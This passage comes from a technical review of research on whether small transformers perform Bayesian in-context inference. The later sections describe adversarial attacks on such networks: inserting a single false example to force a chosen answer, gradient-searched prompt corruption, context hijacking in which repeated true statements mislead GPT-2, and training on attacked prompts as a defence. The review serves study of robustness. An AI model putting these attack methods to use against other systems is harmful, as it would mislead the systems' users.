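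The second test measures the value of copying, which means raising the probability of whatever followed the current token last time. For comparison, a matching network was trained on shuffled sequences, so that it could learn token frequencies but not order. In a setting where the next token depends strongly on the current one, using token order reduced the Bayesian predictor's loss by 0.262 bits per prediction after 64 tokens, and the network's by 0.263. Where order carries no information, trying to use it slightly increased both losses.

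### Shuffled labels

The other two tests change the source, which makes them more relevant to adversarial contexts. In one, the shuffled-label test described earlier, a random permutation of the 64 labels stayed fixed for the whole sequence. A predictor given the true source can predict the shuffled sequence exactly as well as the original. In the setting with strong preferences, its average loss is 3.108 bits per token, compared with 6 bits for a uniform guess.

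Write U and V for the current values of the two parts, as the table from training decodes them, and U′ and V′ for the next ones. A component of the mixture can represent how U′ depends on U and how V′ depends on V, but nothing that links the two parts. The regret that remains however long the sequence gets is therefore

H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V),

where H is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the values before the bar when the values after it are known. The first two terms add up to 5.345 bits and the last is 3.108, which leaves the 2.237 bits given earlier.

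As the sequence grows, the posterior concentrates on the pair of tables with the lowest average log loss, even though that pair is wrong. A predictor that counted which label follows which would eventually predict the shuffled source well, but this mixture has no such component.

After 1,024 tokens, the reference predictor's regret was 2.299 bits, still slightly above this limit. The two-layer network's regret was 2.309 bits, and two four-layer networks came even closer to the reference, at 2.300 and 2.305. The two-layer network's full forecasts were also close to the reference's, with an average divergence below 0.005 bits. The match was worse early on. After 32 tokens, the two-layer network's regret was 0.209 bits higher than the reference's because of the network's own error. For the four-layer networks, the excess was about 0.062 bits.

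### A source that changes midway

In the remaining test, the first 256 tokens come from an ordinary product source. The program then replaces the probability table of one or both parts with a new table drawn from the same prior. The sequence continues from its current token, and neither predictor gets a signal of the change.

Every source in the mixture stays the same for the whole sequence, so the reference predictor pools the old transitions with the new ones, and the old ones distort its forecasts long after the change. At 1,024 tokens, which was 768 tokens after both tables changed, the reference predictor's regret was 0.417 bits and the network's was 0.416. With no change, their regrets were 0.062 and 0.066 bits.

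The theory also predicts that changing both tables will add twice as much regret as changing one, because the mixture forecasts the two parts separately. One new table increased the network's regret by 0.173 bits, so the predicted increase for two was 0.345 bits. The measured increase was 0.350 bits, and the difference is well within the statistical error.

The prediction of 0.345 is twice the network's own measured regret. Any predictor that treats the two parts separately and in the same way would show this doubling, as Feder and Urbanke acknowledge. This match therefore shows that the network kept the parts separate after the change, but the close agreement between the two regrets is better evidence that it followed the mixture.

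A Bayesian predictor can adapt quickly if its mixture includes sources that change. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on changing coins, and both the networks and the exact Bayesian predictor for those coins adjusted quickly after each change. The two papers therefore lead to different expectations about language models. Feder and Urbanke expect a model to adapt to a shift in its text only as fast as a posterior over unchanging sources would. Genewein and colleagues compare natural text to a changing source, since documents often switch topic without notice, and suggest that the ability to adapt quickly also makes models susceptible to prompt injection. Both expectations are Bayesian, but they differ in how much prior weight the mixture gives to a change of source. Neither paper tests them on a language model.

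### Where the coin networks depart from the mixture

Feder and Urbanke also tested the coin networks on altered sources, and one network no longer matched the exact Bayesian mixture. It had been trained on coins of bias 0.2 and 0.8, and they gave it sequences from a coin of bias 0.4. The mixture's forecast converges to 0.2, the nearer of its two components, so its regret approaches 0.151 bits. After 256 flips the network's regret was 0.130 bits, which a forecast of about 0.212 instead of 0.200 would explain.

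The network departed further from the exact mixture when the coin's bias changed from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 flips. In the mixture, each head adds two bits to the log-odds of the 0.8 coin and each tail removes two, so canceling the evidence from the first 128 flips takes roughly another 128. At flip 228, the network's regret was 0.174 bits lower than the mixture's. By flip 256 it was slightly higher, at 0.598 bits against 0.569, which suggests that the network moved from one forecast to the other more gradually than the mixture did.

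On the same sequences, the network trained on all biases stayed within 0.009 bits of its own reference. The difference probably comes from the sequences each network was trained on. When every bias is equally likely, so is every number of heads, so training covers all the counts. A coin of bias 0.2 would give 40% heads in 256 flips less than once in a hundred billion sequences, and the two-bias network trained on only 1.28 million, so its training probably included no such sequence. Feder and Urbanke argue more generally that a network learns to turn counts into forecasts only for the counts that its training prior produces.

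This may also explain why the networks followed the mixture so closely on shuffled labels. The source was new, but each part of the token, taken separately, could still produce counts much like those in training. A new source alone may not make the networks depart from the mixture, so an attacker would look for contexts with unfamiliar counts.

Nobody ran such a search in these experiments. Feder and Urbanke drew the label permutations and the new tables at random and reported averages over 1,024 sequences in each setting, so results for the worst permutation or prefix could be much worse. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) bounds the error on a single source in terms of the average gap. If a network's total average gap is η bits, its total squared forecasting error on a source with prior w can exceed the mixture's by an amount proportional to η/w. The paper also proves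 that no general bound can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The proof replaces the forecasts after a prefix that is very improbable under the mixture with uniform guesses. This barely changes the average loss, as with the rare contexts discussed earlier, but on a source that always produces the prefix, the network makes every one of the bad forecasts. The proof does not show that training would produce such a network.

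The experiments are also small by the standards of language models. All the sources are synthetic and have at most 64 symbols, the largest network has 26 million parameters, and some comparisons rest on a single training run.

### Looking for the posterior inside the network

Matching forecasts do not show how a network computes them, so several groups have looked for the posterior in the network's internal activity. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) used tasks that a network cannot solve by memorizing, and small transformers reproduced the exact posteriors to within 0.001 to 0.0001 bits. The paper divides the work into accumulating evidence, carrying a belief forward as a hidden state changes, and retrieving a stored hypothesis by its content. Transformers did all three in these tests, while LSTMs only accumulated evidence about something fixed.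 That ranking may depend on the tasks, since LSTMs did well on the changing coins of Genewein and colleagues.

In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on a small hidden Markov model. Each posterior over the hidden states can be plotted as a point, and the points that can occur form a fractal pattern. Activity in the networks' final layer had this pattern. Immediately after the attention step, which combines information from earlier tokens, the activity formed a markedly different fractal. Someone who measured only that intermediate stage could wrongly conclude that the network did not represent the posterior.

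*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) proves that if a transformer's internal activity is a sum of vectors, one for each task, weighted by the tasks' posterior probabilities, then two further transformer blocks are enough to approximate the Bayesian forecast. This is one way a transformer could turn a posterior into a forecast, but a trained network could use another.

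A pattern in the activity could also be a by-product that doesn't affect the forecast. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, tested this by changing the activity and measuring the result. They trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on groups of three tokens in random order. One token shows the value of a cause, plus or minus, and the other two show its effects. Each effect matches the cause with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on which of three alphabets the group uses.

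At a probability of 0.8, an effect adds two bits to the log-odds of the value it matches, so two effects that agree should give four bits and two that disagree should cancel. Mohammadpour and Franke found a direction in the network's activity that distinguishes plus, minus and undecided, but doesn't show how many effects the network has read. The final normalization step accounts for the amount of evidence. It divides the activity by its overall size, which is smaller after two effects than after one, so the division magnifies the belief.

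They then shifted the activity along this direction and checked two forecasts. If the probability that the cause is plus rises to 0.9, the probability that an unseen effect is plus should become 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74. Across the shifts they tried, the two forecasts moved together approximately as Bayes' rule requires. This is stronger evidence than a match in loss, because the forecasts would not be expected to stay consistent if the network produced each by a separate rule.

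For one alphabet in each network, Mohammadpour and Franke left out all training on inferring the cause from both effects. The networks still combined the effects in the right direction, but updated too little. A single effect moved the log-odds by the correct amount, but two agreeing effects moved them by less than twice as much. The network's activity shrank only 67% as much as it did for the other alphabets, so the final step magnified the belief too little. The mechanism carried over to an untrained combination of familiar tokens, but it got the size of the update wrong, which the exact mixture would not have done. Mohammadpour and Franke caution that their results do not transfer directly to large models.

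## Small networks trained on a limited range of tasks

Small networks made the same mistakes as the reference Bayesian predictor on shuffled labels. But networks trained on a limited range of tasks often predict differently from the reference when the task is new, and sometimes they do better. In most of these experiments, researchers draw the training tasks from part of a wider family and the test tasks from the rest. The reference predictor gives each test task a prior of zero, so no amount of evidence can raise the task's posterior above zero. The network may or may not share this limit, because its errors on such prompts hardly affect the training loss.

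### A predictor that memorizes and one that generalizes

Suppose the training program picks three coins, with biases of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, from a family in which every bias is equally likely, and generates all the training sequences from them. The memorizing predictor is the Bayes mixture over just these three coins. The generalizing predictor is the Bayes mixture over the whole family, and it assigns heads a probability of (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2).

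On the training coins, the memorizing predictor does better. After nine heads in ten flips, it gives heads a probability of 0.89, while the generalizing predictor gives 0.83. On a new coin of bias 0.7, the generalizing predictor does better. After 70 heads in 100 flips, its forecast is 0.70, while the memorizing predictor's is 0.50 because, of the three training coins, the fair one fits the flips best. The memorizing predictor will continue to lose about 0.12 bits per flip compared with a predictor that uses the true bias.

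The memorizing predictor is the reference Bayesian predictor here because the three coins make up the whole training distribution. A network that produces the generalizing forecasts departs from the reference, even though those forecasts also follow Bayes' rule, with a broader prior.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trace this comparison to Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), who trained networks on linear regression tasks in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*. Each task is a list of weights, each example pairs some input numbers with their weighted sum, and the network has to predict the sum for a new input. The memorizing predictor averages the weight lists from training, each in proportion to its posterior probability. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression,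 which fits the weights to the examples while keeping them small. With few training tasks the networks behaved like the memorizing predictor, and past a threshold number of tasks they behaved like ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues called this "non-Bayesian" because ridge regression isn't optimal for the finite set of tasks in training.

### Which predictor the network comes to resemble

Wurgaft and colleagues looked for the same pattern in three settings. In the first, each task is an urn with fixed proportions of several types of ball, and the network predicts the next ball drawn. The second is linear regression. In the third, the network reads noisy copies of labelled items and predicts the missing label of one of them. In each setting, they varied the number of training tasks and the length of training, then measured how far the network's predictions were from each predictor's.

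Networks trained on more tasks memorized less and generalized more, as Raventós and colleagues had found. But with an intermediate number of tasks, a network first resembled the generalizing predictor and then, with longer training, the memorizing one, so it lost its ability to handle new tasks.

To explain this, Wurgaft and colleagues treat training itself as a Bayesian choice between the two predictors. After N training steps, the log-odds in favour of memorizing are

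γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β).

Here ΔL is the amount by which memorizing lowers the average loss on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, estimated by compressing each predictor's code and data. The numbers α, β and γ are fitted to the networks. A memorizing predictor has to store every training task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks. Early in training the complexity term dominates and favours generalizing. The loss term grows with N and can eventually overtake it, but this takes longer when there are more tasks.

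If these log-odds correspond to a weight p on memorizing, the formula predicts that the network's forecast will be

p · (memorizing forecast) + (1 − p) · (generalizing forecast).

With only three fitted parameters, the formula fits checkpoints from 11 training runs very well. It also worked for combinations of training length and number of tasks not used in the fitting. Across 72 sets of conditions, it explained an average of 97% of the variance in the regression networks' predictions. The mean rank correlation was 0.97 in the urn setting, and the mean agreement was 0.92 in classification.

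In the urn experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues, even networks with many training tasks drifted slowly towards memorizing. This conflicts with the claim by Raventós and colleagues that a network with enough training tasks only gets closer to the generalizing predictor as training continues. Wider networks also memorized more, which suggests that the penalty for complexity may be smaller in larger models.

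Wurgaft and colleagues argue that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. Learning the generalizing predictor can be optimal for a learner that prefers simple solutions, even if it doesn't minimize the training loss. They defined both predictors independently of the network's answers and then predicted results in conditions they had not fitted, so their account does more than relabel a failure as a success.

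The formula is less informative about unusual prompts, because the weight p depends on the training run and stays the same whatever the prompt contains. In the three-coin example with p at 0.9, a true Bayes mixture of the two predictors would have shifted 99% of its weight to the generalizing one after 70 heads in 100 flips, because the memorizing one had predicted the flips so badly. The fixed average would still forecast heads at 0.52 and keep losing about 0.1 bits per flip. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula only to sequences from the training tasks, where this difference matters much less, and they name out-of-distribution prompts as an important next step. Their results therefore don't show whether a network that mostly memorizes will change its approach when the prompt shows that memorizing has failed.

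### Regression on part of a sphere

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, restricted the training tasks by direction as well as by number. Each task is a list of ten regression weights whose squares add up to one, so it is a point on a sphere in ten-dimensional space. The training tasks come from a cap, the set of points on the sphere within a chosen angle of a fixed pole. A cap of 180° is the whole sphere. They trained 12 transformers on caps from 15° to 180°, gave them prompts of 50 examples, and tested them on tasks from narrow bands at different angles from the pole.

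Networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. Networks trained on wider caps did about equally well everywhere, including on tasks almost opposite the pole. When Goddard and colleagues added noise to the examples, this transition moved to about 135°. Changing the number of layers (from two to ten) or the number of dimensions did not move it. A 120° cap covers 94% of the sphere in ten dimensions but only 75% in three, so the transition does not seem to depend on covering a fixed share of the possible tasks.

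The reference Bayesian predictor can't generalize in this way. Its prior puts no weight on tasks outside the cap, so for those tasks it can at best settle on the closest task inside. If the cap extends 120° from the pole and the test task lies 175° from the pole, the closest available task is 55° away. Predicting with it gives a mean squared error of 0.85, hardly better than the error of 1 from always answering zero. Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 networks, varying both the cap and the number of training tasks, from 4 to 2,048. The networks with wide caps and many training tasks had errors below 0.04 on such test tasks.

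Goddard and colleagues attribute this success to the networks' failure to fit the Bayesian solution for their training distribution. The success therefore counts against the Bayesian account, even though departing from that solution made the predictions far better. The wide-cap networks performed much like ordinary least squares, which fits the weights to the examples without using a prior.

Using the prior would reduce these networks' training loss only slightly. Without noise, ten examples are normally enough to determine ten weights, so the prior affects only the first few of the 50 predictions in a prompt. A wide cap also excludes few tasks, so using that restriction barely improves even those early predictions. A narrow cap is more informative, and networks trained on narrow caps beat least squares on short prompts. This probably explains part of the transition, but Goddard and colleagues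 have no analytic theory of where it occurs.

They also report that some of other groups' transformers failed when the distribution of the inputs changed, and that others failed when the relation between input and output changed or when the test tasks were orthogonal to all the training tasks. The success on the sphere may depend on every test task being another linear function, with inputs drawn exactly as in training.

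### Prompts that no component could have produced

When the examples in the sphere experiment contain no noise, the reference predictor's posterior is undefined for a full prompt of examples from a task outside the cap. No task inside the cap could have produced that prompt, so every component gives it a probability of zero, and applying Bayes' rule means dividing zero by zero. If the examples contained a tiny amount of noise, the posterior would concentrate on the closest task inside the cap.

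The same thing happens with languages that have strict rules. Suppose that every training string consists of some a's followed by an equal number of b's. No training string could begin with b, so a prompt that does breaks the rule about order. A network might still follow the rule about numbers and add enough a's to match the b's. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models keep following one rule when the prompt breaks another.

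*Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* (Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) reports from small-scale experiments that transformers can generalize compositionally even where the Bayesian posterior is undefined. A related abstract, *Transcending Bayesian Inference*, suggests that the networks learn general algorithms instead of only fitting the training mixture. Ujváry and colleagues conclude that no form of generalized Bayesian inference that uses only the training data can explain the behaviour. The restriction to training data matters because a mixture with added components for strings whose letters are in the wrong order would have a well-defined posterior and might make the same predictions. But anyone who adds such components needs a reason beyond the training data to expect them in the network.

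Ujváry and colleagues also found that transformers are less prone than exact Bayesian inference to put all their weight on one component. An undated note, *A Research Question*, explains why this can be an advantage. Suppose a network trains on coins that land heads either one third or two thirds of the time, and then reads flips of a fair coin. The ideal forecast is one half, which the mixture could produce by giving both components equal weight. Bayes' rule usually does not keep the weights equal, because each head adds one bit to the log-odds of the two-thirds coin and each tail subtracts one, so the log-odds tend to move further from zero as the flips accumulate. After 100 flips of a fair coin, one of the two components has a posterior above 0.94 about three quarters of the time.

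Tempered Bayesian inference, which scales all the evidence by one factor, slows this collapse if the factor is below one. With a surplus of ten heads, the exact mixture gives heads a probability of 0.67. If each flip counted for a tenth as much, the probability would be 0.56, which is closer to the truth. On a coin of bias 0.4, Feder and Urbanke's two-bias network deviated from its mixture in the same direction. Large models also seem to discount evidence in long prompts, but their discount grows with the number of examples.

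Slower updating helps only when the true source lies between the components. If the source is one of the components, as it always is in training, a tempered predictor identifies it later than necessary and has a higher loss. A network that puts less weight on the leading component than Bayes' rule requires therefore does better on some misspecified prompts, but would do worse on ordinary ones if it behaved the same way there.

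### A larger shift than in training

Departures from the reference can also do harm. Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to sort points into two classes. Each prompt contains 32 labelled points in 16 dimensions and one unlabelled point. The points of each class scatter around a centre, with a standard deviation of one in every dimension, and the two centres are two units apart. Each prompt also moves both centres by the same random shift. This shift is unrelated to the class, but the network has to estimate it to locate the boundary between the classes.

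The correct evidence is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the point is under one class than under the other. During training, the shift had a standard deviation of 3 in each dimension. The networks classified 78.3% of new points correctly, and their log-odds correlated at 0.86 with the true ratio. When Chaudhry and Gadkari raised the standard deviation to 9, accuracy fell to 64.7% (±4.8 points across three training runs) and the correlation fell to 0.57. They conclude that the networks had learned an approximation that works only near the training range.

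The reference predictor's Gaussian prior gives some weight to every possible shift, but extremely little to the larger ones. A shift of the size typical in the test would occur in training less than once in 10²¹ prompts.

Chaudhry and Gadkari compared the networks with an oracle that used the true centres and classified 84.6% of points correctly. They did not run a Bayesian predictor with the training prior, but one can estimate its accuracy. With 32 examples, the prior pulls the estimated shift towards zero by (1/9) / (32 + 1/9), or about 0.35%. If the true shift in some direction is 9, the resulting error is about 0.03 units, compared with two units between the centres. The exact Bayesian predictor should therefore lose almost no accuracy when the shifts triple in size.

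Any predictor that has to infer the centres from 32 noisy points makes some error in both the direction and the position of the boundary. Allowing for both errors, the same kind of estimate gives a Bayesian accuracy of about 79% on ordinary prompts. The networks were within about a point of that, so on this estimate most of their six-point gap to the oracle comes from the limited evidence in the prompt. On the larger shifts, they fell about 14 points behind the Bayesian predictor.

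A theoretical paper, *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), describes a similar pattern. It splits a network's error into two parts: the uncertainty that even the exact Bayesian predictor has, and the gap between the network and that predictor. When the inputs come from a different distribution than in pretraining, the gap includes an added penalty proportional to the distance between the two distributions. The first part depends only on the new distribution.

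### More examples than in training

Other prompts are unusual only in their length. The exact Bayesian predictor can use any number of examples, and more examples from the same source improve its forecasts on average. A network's ability to use the extra examples depends on how it calculates its forecasts.

Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, tested transformers on Gaussian process regression, in which the network predicts values of an unknown smooth function from noisy examples. An exact formula gives the correct Bayesian forecast. They trained the transformers on prompts of 64 to 128 examples and tested them on prompts of 40 to 200. In one design, the attention step adds up contributions from all the examples. Its forecasts moved sharply away from the Bayesian ones outside the training range. The other design also divides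 this sum by the total weight of the examples, as ordinary language models do, and it stayed accurate across the whole test range.

Their mathematical analysis explains the difference by showing that the layers of a transformer can calculate the Bayesian forecast by repeated correction. Each layer compares the current estimate with the examples and moves it part of the way towards the answer. If the corrections are too large, the estimate overshoots by more each time. Without division by the total weight, every added example makes the total correction larger, so the largest safe step shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n examples. A step suited to 128 examples can then be too large for 200. Dividing by the total weight keeps the largest safe step roughly constant.

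Even with the division, the calculation converges more slowly as examples are added, and a network has a fixed number of layers in which to finish it. Kang and colleagues prove that, in their construction, a number of layers proportional to n is enough to keep the error below a chosen level. In tests with up to 1,024 examples, deeper networks and longer training prompts both improved the forecasts. But for any given network, the calculation error grew with the length of the prompt, even though the exact forecast becomes better informed with more examples.

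The proof shows that a transformer could calculate in this way, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces one that does. Kang and colleagues also built some of the structure from the proof into the networks they trained. Some evidence from outside such controlled settings suggests that networks can handle prompts much longer than those they were trained on. Kang and colleagues note that TabPFNv2, a transformer for predicting values in tables, was trained on at most 2,048 examples at a time and remains highly competitive with up to 10,000.

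### What the training loss leaves undecided

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that language models are non-identifiable, meaning that models with the same or nearly the same distribution over training text can behave very differently elsewhere. Similarly, least squares and the Bayesian predictor for a wide cap make nearly the same predictions on the training tasks, but only least squares can solve the tasks on the far side of the sphere.

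The results depended on features that the Bayesian description leaves out, which in the urn experiments were the network's width and training time. In the regressions of Kang and colleagues, a single division in the attention step determined whether the forecasts stayed close to the Bayesian ones. Someone who knew only the training distribution would have had the right reference predictor in each case, but would have underestimated the networks on the sphere and overestimated them on the larger shifts.

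## Attacks on small networks: corrupted examples and inputs that are not tokens

The researchers in these experiments chose unusual prompts without first checking how the network would respond. An attacker instead looks for a prompt that moves the network's forecast to a chosen value. Many of the attacks on small networks would also have misled the reference Bayesian predictor.

Bayesian inference offers no general protection against adversarial inputs. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found that even fairly simple attacks misled Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many parameter settings, weighted by each setting's posterior probability given the training data. The attacks also misled networks that used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that usually comes closer to the true posterior than faster approximations do. Feng and colleagues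 also found conceptual and experimental errors in earlier papers that had claimed such networks naturally resist adversarial inputs.

### One false pair among ten

Suppose a predictor reads ten pairs of numbers (x, y) and has to estimate the slope w in y = wx + noise. The prior for the slope is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise is also normal with variance 1. The Bayesian estimate is

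w = (sum of x·y) / (sum of x² + 1).

A cruder method takes a single step of gradient descent on the squared error, starting from a slope of zero. With a suitable step size, the resulting slope is the average of x·y over the pairs. Nine of the ten pairs are uncorrupted and equal to (1, 0), and an attacker chooses the tenth.

| Tenth pair | Bayesian slope | Slope after one gradient step |
|---|---|---|
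| (1, 0), honest | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 110) | 110 / 11 = 10 | 110 / 10 = 11 |
| (100, 1) | 100 / 10,010 ≈ 0.01 | 100 / 10 = 10 |

The pair (1, 110) leads both methods to a wrong answer. A slope of 10 fits none of the pairs, missing the correct ones by 10 and the false one by 100. But under normal noise, the log-probability of an error falls with its square, so one huge error lowers the total log-probability more than several moderate ones. The squared errors plus the prior's penalty total 11,000 for a slope of 10, lower than the 12,100 for a slope of zero. The inference is correct given the assumption that errors of 110 practically never happen, but that assumption is wrong.

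A Bayesian predictor would resist this attack if it assumed that the noise follows a Cauchy distribution, whose heavy tails allow an occasional enormous error. The estimated slope would then stay within 0.01 of zero, because the nine uncorrupted pairs are consistent with each other and the tenth looks like one of these rare errors. This change of assumption serves the same purpose as adding the "staged" writer to the mixture of two writers.

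The pair (100, 1) distorts only the gradient step's estimate. In the Bayesian calculation, a large input gives a very precise estimate of the slope, here about 0.01. The gradient step multiplies the output by the input but does not divide by the sum of squared inputs, so a large input magnifies the pair's influence. If the output is fixed at 1, an attacker who chooses the input cannot raise the Bayesian slope above 0.16 but can make the gradient step produce any value.

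An answer of 10 after the first attack is therefore weak evidence about whether a network is Bayesian, but the same answer after the second attack would rule out this Bayesian estimator.

### Forcing a chosen answer from a transformer

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, attacked transformers in this way. The tasks were linear regression, with 20 numbers in each input and no noise in the outputs (labels). Each prompt held 40 examples and a question. The attacker replaces some of the examples to make the transformer give a chosen wrong answer to the question.

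They first analysed a linear transformer with one layer, a simplified network whose attention step leaves out the usual normalization. After training on these tasks, its answer to a question q is

(1/M) · (sum of yᵢxᵢ over the M examples) · W q,

where W is a matrix that the network learned. This amounts to one gradient step. Anwar and colleagues proved that an attacker can force any answer at all by replacing a single example, whichever one it is and however long the network has trained. The attacker can draw an ordinary input and choose its label, or keep any nonzero label and choose the input.

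The attack on the label would also work on the exact Bayesian predictor for normal noise, because its answer is a linear function of each label too, so a large enough label can move it to any value. The attack on the input can change the Bayesian answer only by a limited amount, as in the one-dimensional example. A huge input with an ordinary label implies that the weight in that input's direction is close to zero. This removes roughly one direction from the Bayesian estimate, which may still change the answer a good deal.

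Anwar and colleagues then attacked standard transformers with the GPT-2 architecture, trained on the same tasks. They searched for damaging examples by following the gradient of the network's error with respect to the prompt. In an eight-layer network, altering the input of one example was enough to bring the answer very close to the target. When they altered only labels, they usually had to change several.

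Because the training tasks contain no noise, the exact posterior is normally undefined for a prompt with a false example, as it was for tasks outside the cap. If we allow a tiny amount of noise, the Bayesian estimate approaches ordinary least squares, since there are more examples than weights. Least squares is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the reference predictor. Anwar and colleagues attacked least squares in the same way and found a similar pattern, in which altering one input worked much better than altering one label. In principle, changing a single label can push least squares to any answer, so the label attacks were weak because the search was limited. This could also explain why label attacks on the transformers were weak.

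Longer prompts made the transformers harder to mislead when the number of false examples was fixed, but not when the proportion was fixed. The Bayesian slope in the worked example behaves similarly. With ten more correct pairs, the label of 110 moves the slope to only 5.2, but two such labels among twenty pairs move it to 10.5. These attacks would therefore succeed, and depend on prompt length, in much the same way if the transformers were following the reference predictor.

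### Whether one attack fools another predictor

A better test is to give one predictor a prompt designed to mislead another. If the two calculate their answers the same way, both should give the same wrong answer.

The attacks derived from the one-layer theorem made linear transformers trained in the ordinary way output the answer the attacker chose. In the GPT-2-style networks, the attacks caused large errors but did not produce the chosen answer. Anwar and colleagues conclude that these networks do not perform the single gradient step that some earlier work had suggested.

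Other researchers had proposed that such networks perform least squares. When Anwar and colleagues altered inputs to mislead least squares, some of the transformers gave similar wrong answers. Prompts designed to mislead the transformers made their answers differ much more from those of least squares, and the gap grew as the target moved further from the honest answer. These networks seem to share the weaknesses of least squares and to have others of their own. When the attacker altered labels instead, attacks on least squares and attacks on transformers differed in this way only for networks with 12 and 16 layers, and the 16-layer networks behaved anomalously throughout.

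Attacks also transferred poorly between some of the transformers. A prompt designed for one network with three or six layers usually misled another that differed only in the random seed of its training. Attacks transferred less and less often as the number of layers grew, although the networks did about equally well on ordinary prompts. Two networks that both matched the reference predictor would give the same answer to the same prompt, so if an attack forces its target answer from only one network, at least one of the two has departed from the reference. The comparison does not identify the cause, and Anwar and colleagues note that the networks could still be running the same algorithm with different parameters.

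### Training on attacked prompts

Anwar and colleagues also attacked the networks' prompts during training, which made the networks much harder to mislead. Training with three false examples per prompt also made networks considerably more robust to attacks with seven, especially when the attacks altered inputs. Adding 100,000 steps of this training to an ordinary network worked about as well as using it from the start. Training against false inputs hardly reduced accuracy on unaltered prompts, but training against false labels reduced it moderately.

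The uncorrupted examples contain enough information for this. After seven replacements, the true weights still fit 33 examples exactly, whereas any other weights can fit at most 26 (the seven corrupted examples and, barring coincidences, 19 uncorrupted ones). A predictor that chose the weights fitting the most examples would always be right. Finding those weights efficiently is hard in general, and Anwar and colleagues regard the networks' success as surprising, though they caution that linear regression is a simple task.

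Robustness gained by training on attacked prompts is compatible with the Bayesian account. Such training changes the training distribution, so the new reference predictor has components that contain false examples and would learn to discount them. But nobody can calculate that predictor in advance, because the attacks depend on the network's weights and change during training.

Statisticians face a related problem when they train networks to estimate posteriors for scientific simulators. Khoo, Prangle and colleagues (*Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation*, 2026) note that these networks can give poor estimates when real observations differ from the simulated training data. They leave the trained network unchanged and adjust the summary of the observations that it takes as input. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*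 (2025) describes an earlier defence against adversarial attacks on these networks, which makes them more robust but their posteriors somewhat less accurate.

### Misleading a network with true examples

In context hijacking, an attacker uses true statements in the prompt to lead a model to a wrong answer. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with GPT-2, which correctly names tennis as Rafael Nadal's best sport but answers "basketball" after the prompt repeats the true statement that he is not good at basketball. This took two copies of the statement for the 12-layer version, eight for the 24-layer version and eleven for the 36-layer version. These versions also differ in width, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth.

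To explain the pattern, Li and colleagues analysed linear transformers that classify points by which side of a boundary they fall on. Each task has its own boundary, but the boundaries cluster around a typical one, which the network can memorize in training. The attacker finds the point on the boundary closest to the question, gives it the opposite label to the question's correct one, and repeats it N times. The label is correct in the sense that a point just across the boundary would have it.

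They showed that a linear transformer with L layers can perform L steps of gradient descent on the examples, and they worked out the best starting point and step size for the training tasks. The best start is the typical boundary, and the best step shrinks roughly as 1/(nL), where n is the number of examples in a training prompt. For inputs with d dimensions, the error under attack is then at most

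c₁ − c₂ · (1 − a/L)^L, with a proportional to N·d/n.

Here c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, and the formula for a leaves out logarithmic factors. More copies raise this limit, while longer training prompts and more layers lower it. Adding layers helps only up to a point. If a is 0.5, for example, the bracketed term raised to its exponent is 0.50 for one layer and 0.60 for eight, and it never exceeds 0.61, however many layers there are. The result also assumes that the training prompts are long compared with d² and dL, that every boundary lies within 90 degrees of the typical one, and that N is at most about n/d.

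The experiments agreed with the upper limit on error, which falls with depth but doesn't prove that the error itself falls. As the number of copies increased, the accuracy of trained linear transformers dropped towards 50%, but more slowly in deeper networks and in those trained on longer prompts. Anwar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from depth, but they allowed arbitrary false examples and searched for the best attack on each network separately, so both findings can be right.

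Only the first copy can change the exact Bayesian predictor's posterior on these classification tasks. It rules out every boundary that would give that point the other label, so all the remaining boundaries already predict the label of any later copy. In gradient descent, however, each copy acts as new evidence. The steady loss of accuracy as N grows is therefore a departure from the Bayesian predictor.

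A single copy could still mislead the Bayesian predictor. With a uniform prior over boundary directions, 20-dimensional inputs and a question one unit from the boundary, the exact posterior after one copy would give the wrong label a probability of about 93%, because the example is so close to the question. For GPT-2, the reference predictor is unknown, and repetition could count as evidence if the training text often repeats its subject.

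### Altering the question

An attacker can also leave the examples alone and shift the question slightly. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, compared networks with the robust Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can achieve against such an attacker, even with full knowledge of the task. For two classes with opposite means and the same normal spread, the best rule adds up the features of the question, giving each a weight of

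mean / (variance + τ),

provided that the features are independent. The number τ is zero when there is no attack and increases with the distance that the attacker can move the question.

For example, one feature might have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and a second, equally informative feature might have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the attacker can move the question by a distance of 0.5, τ is about 0.3.

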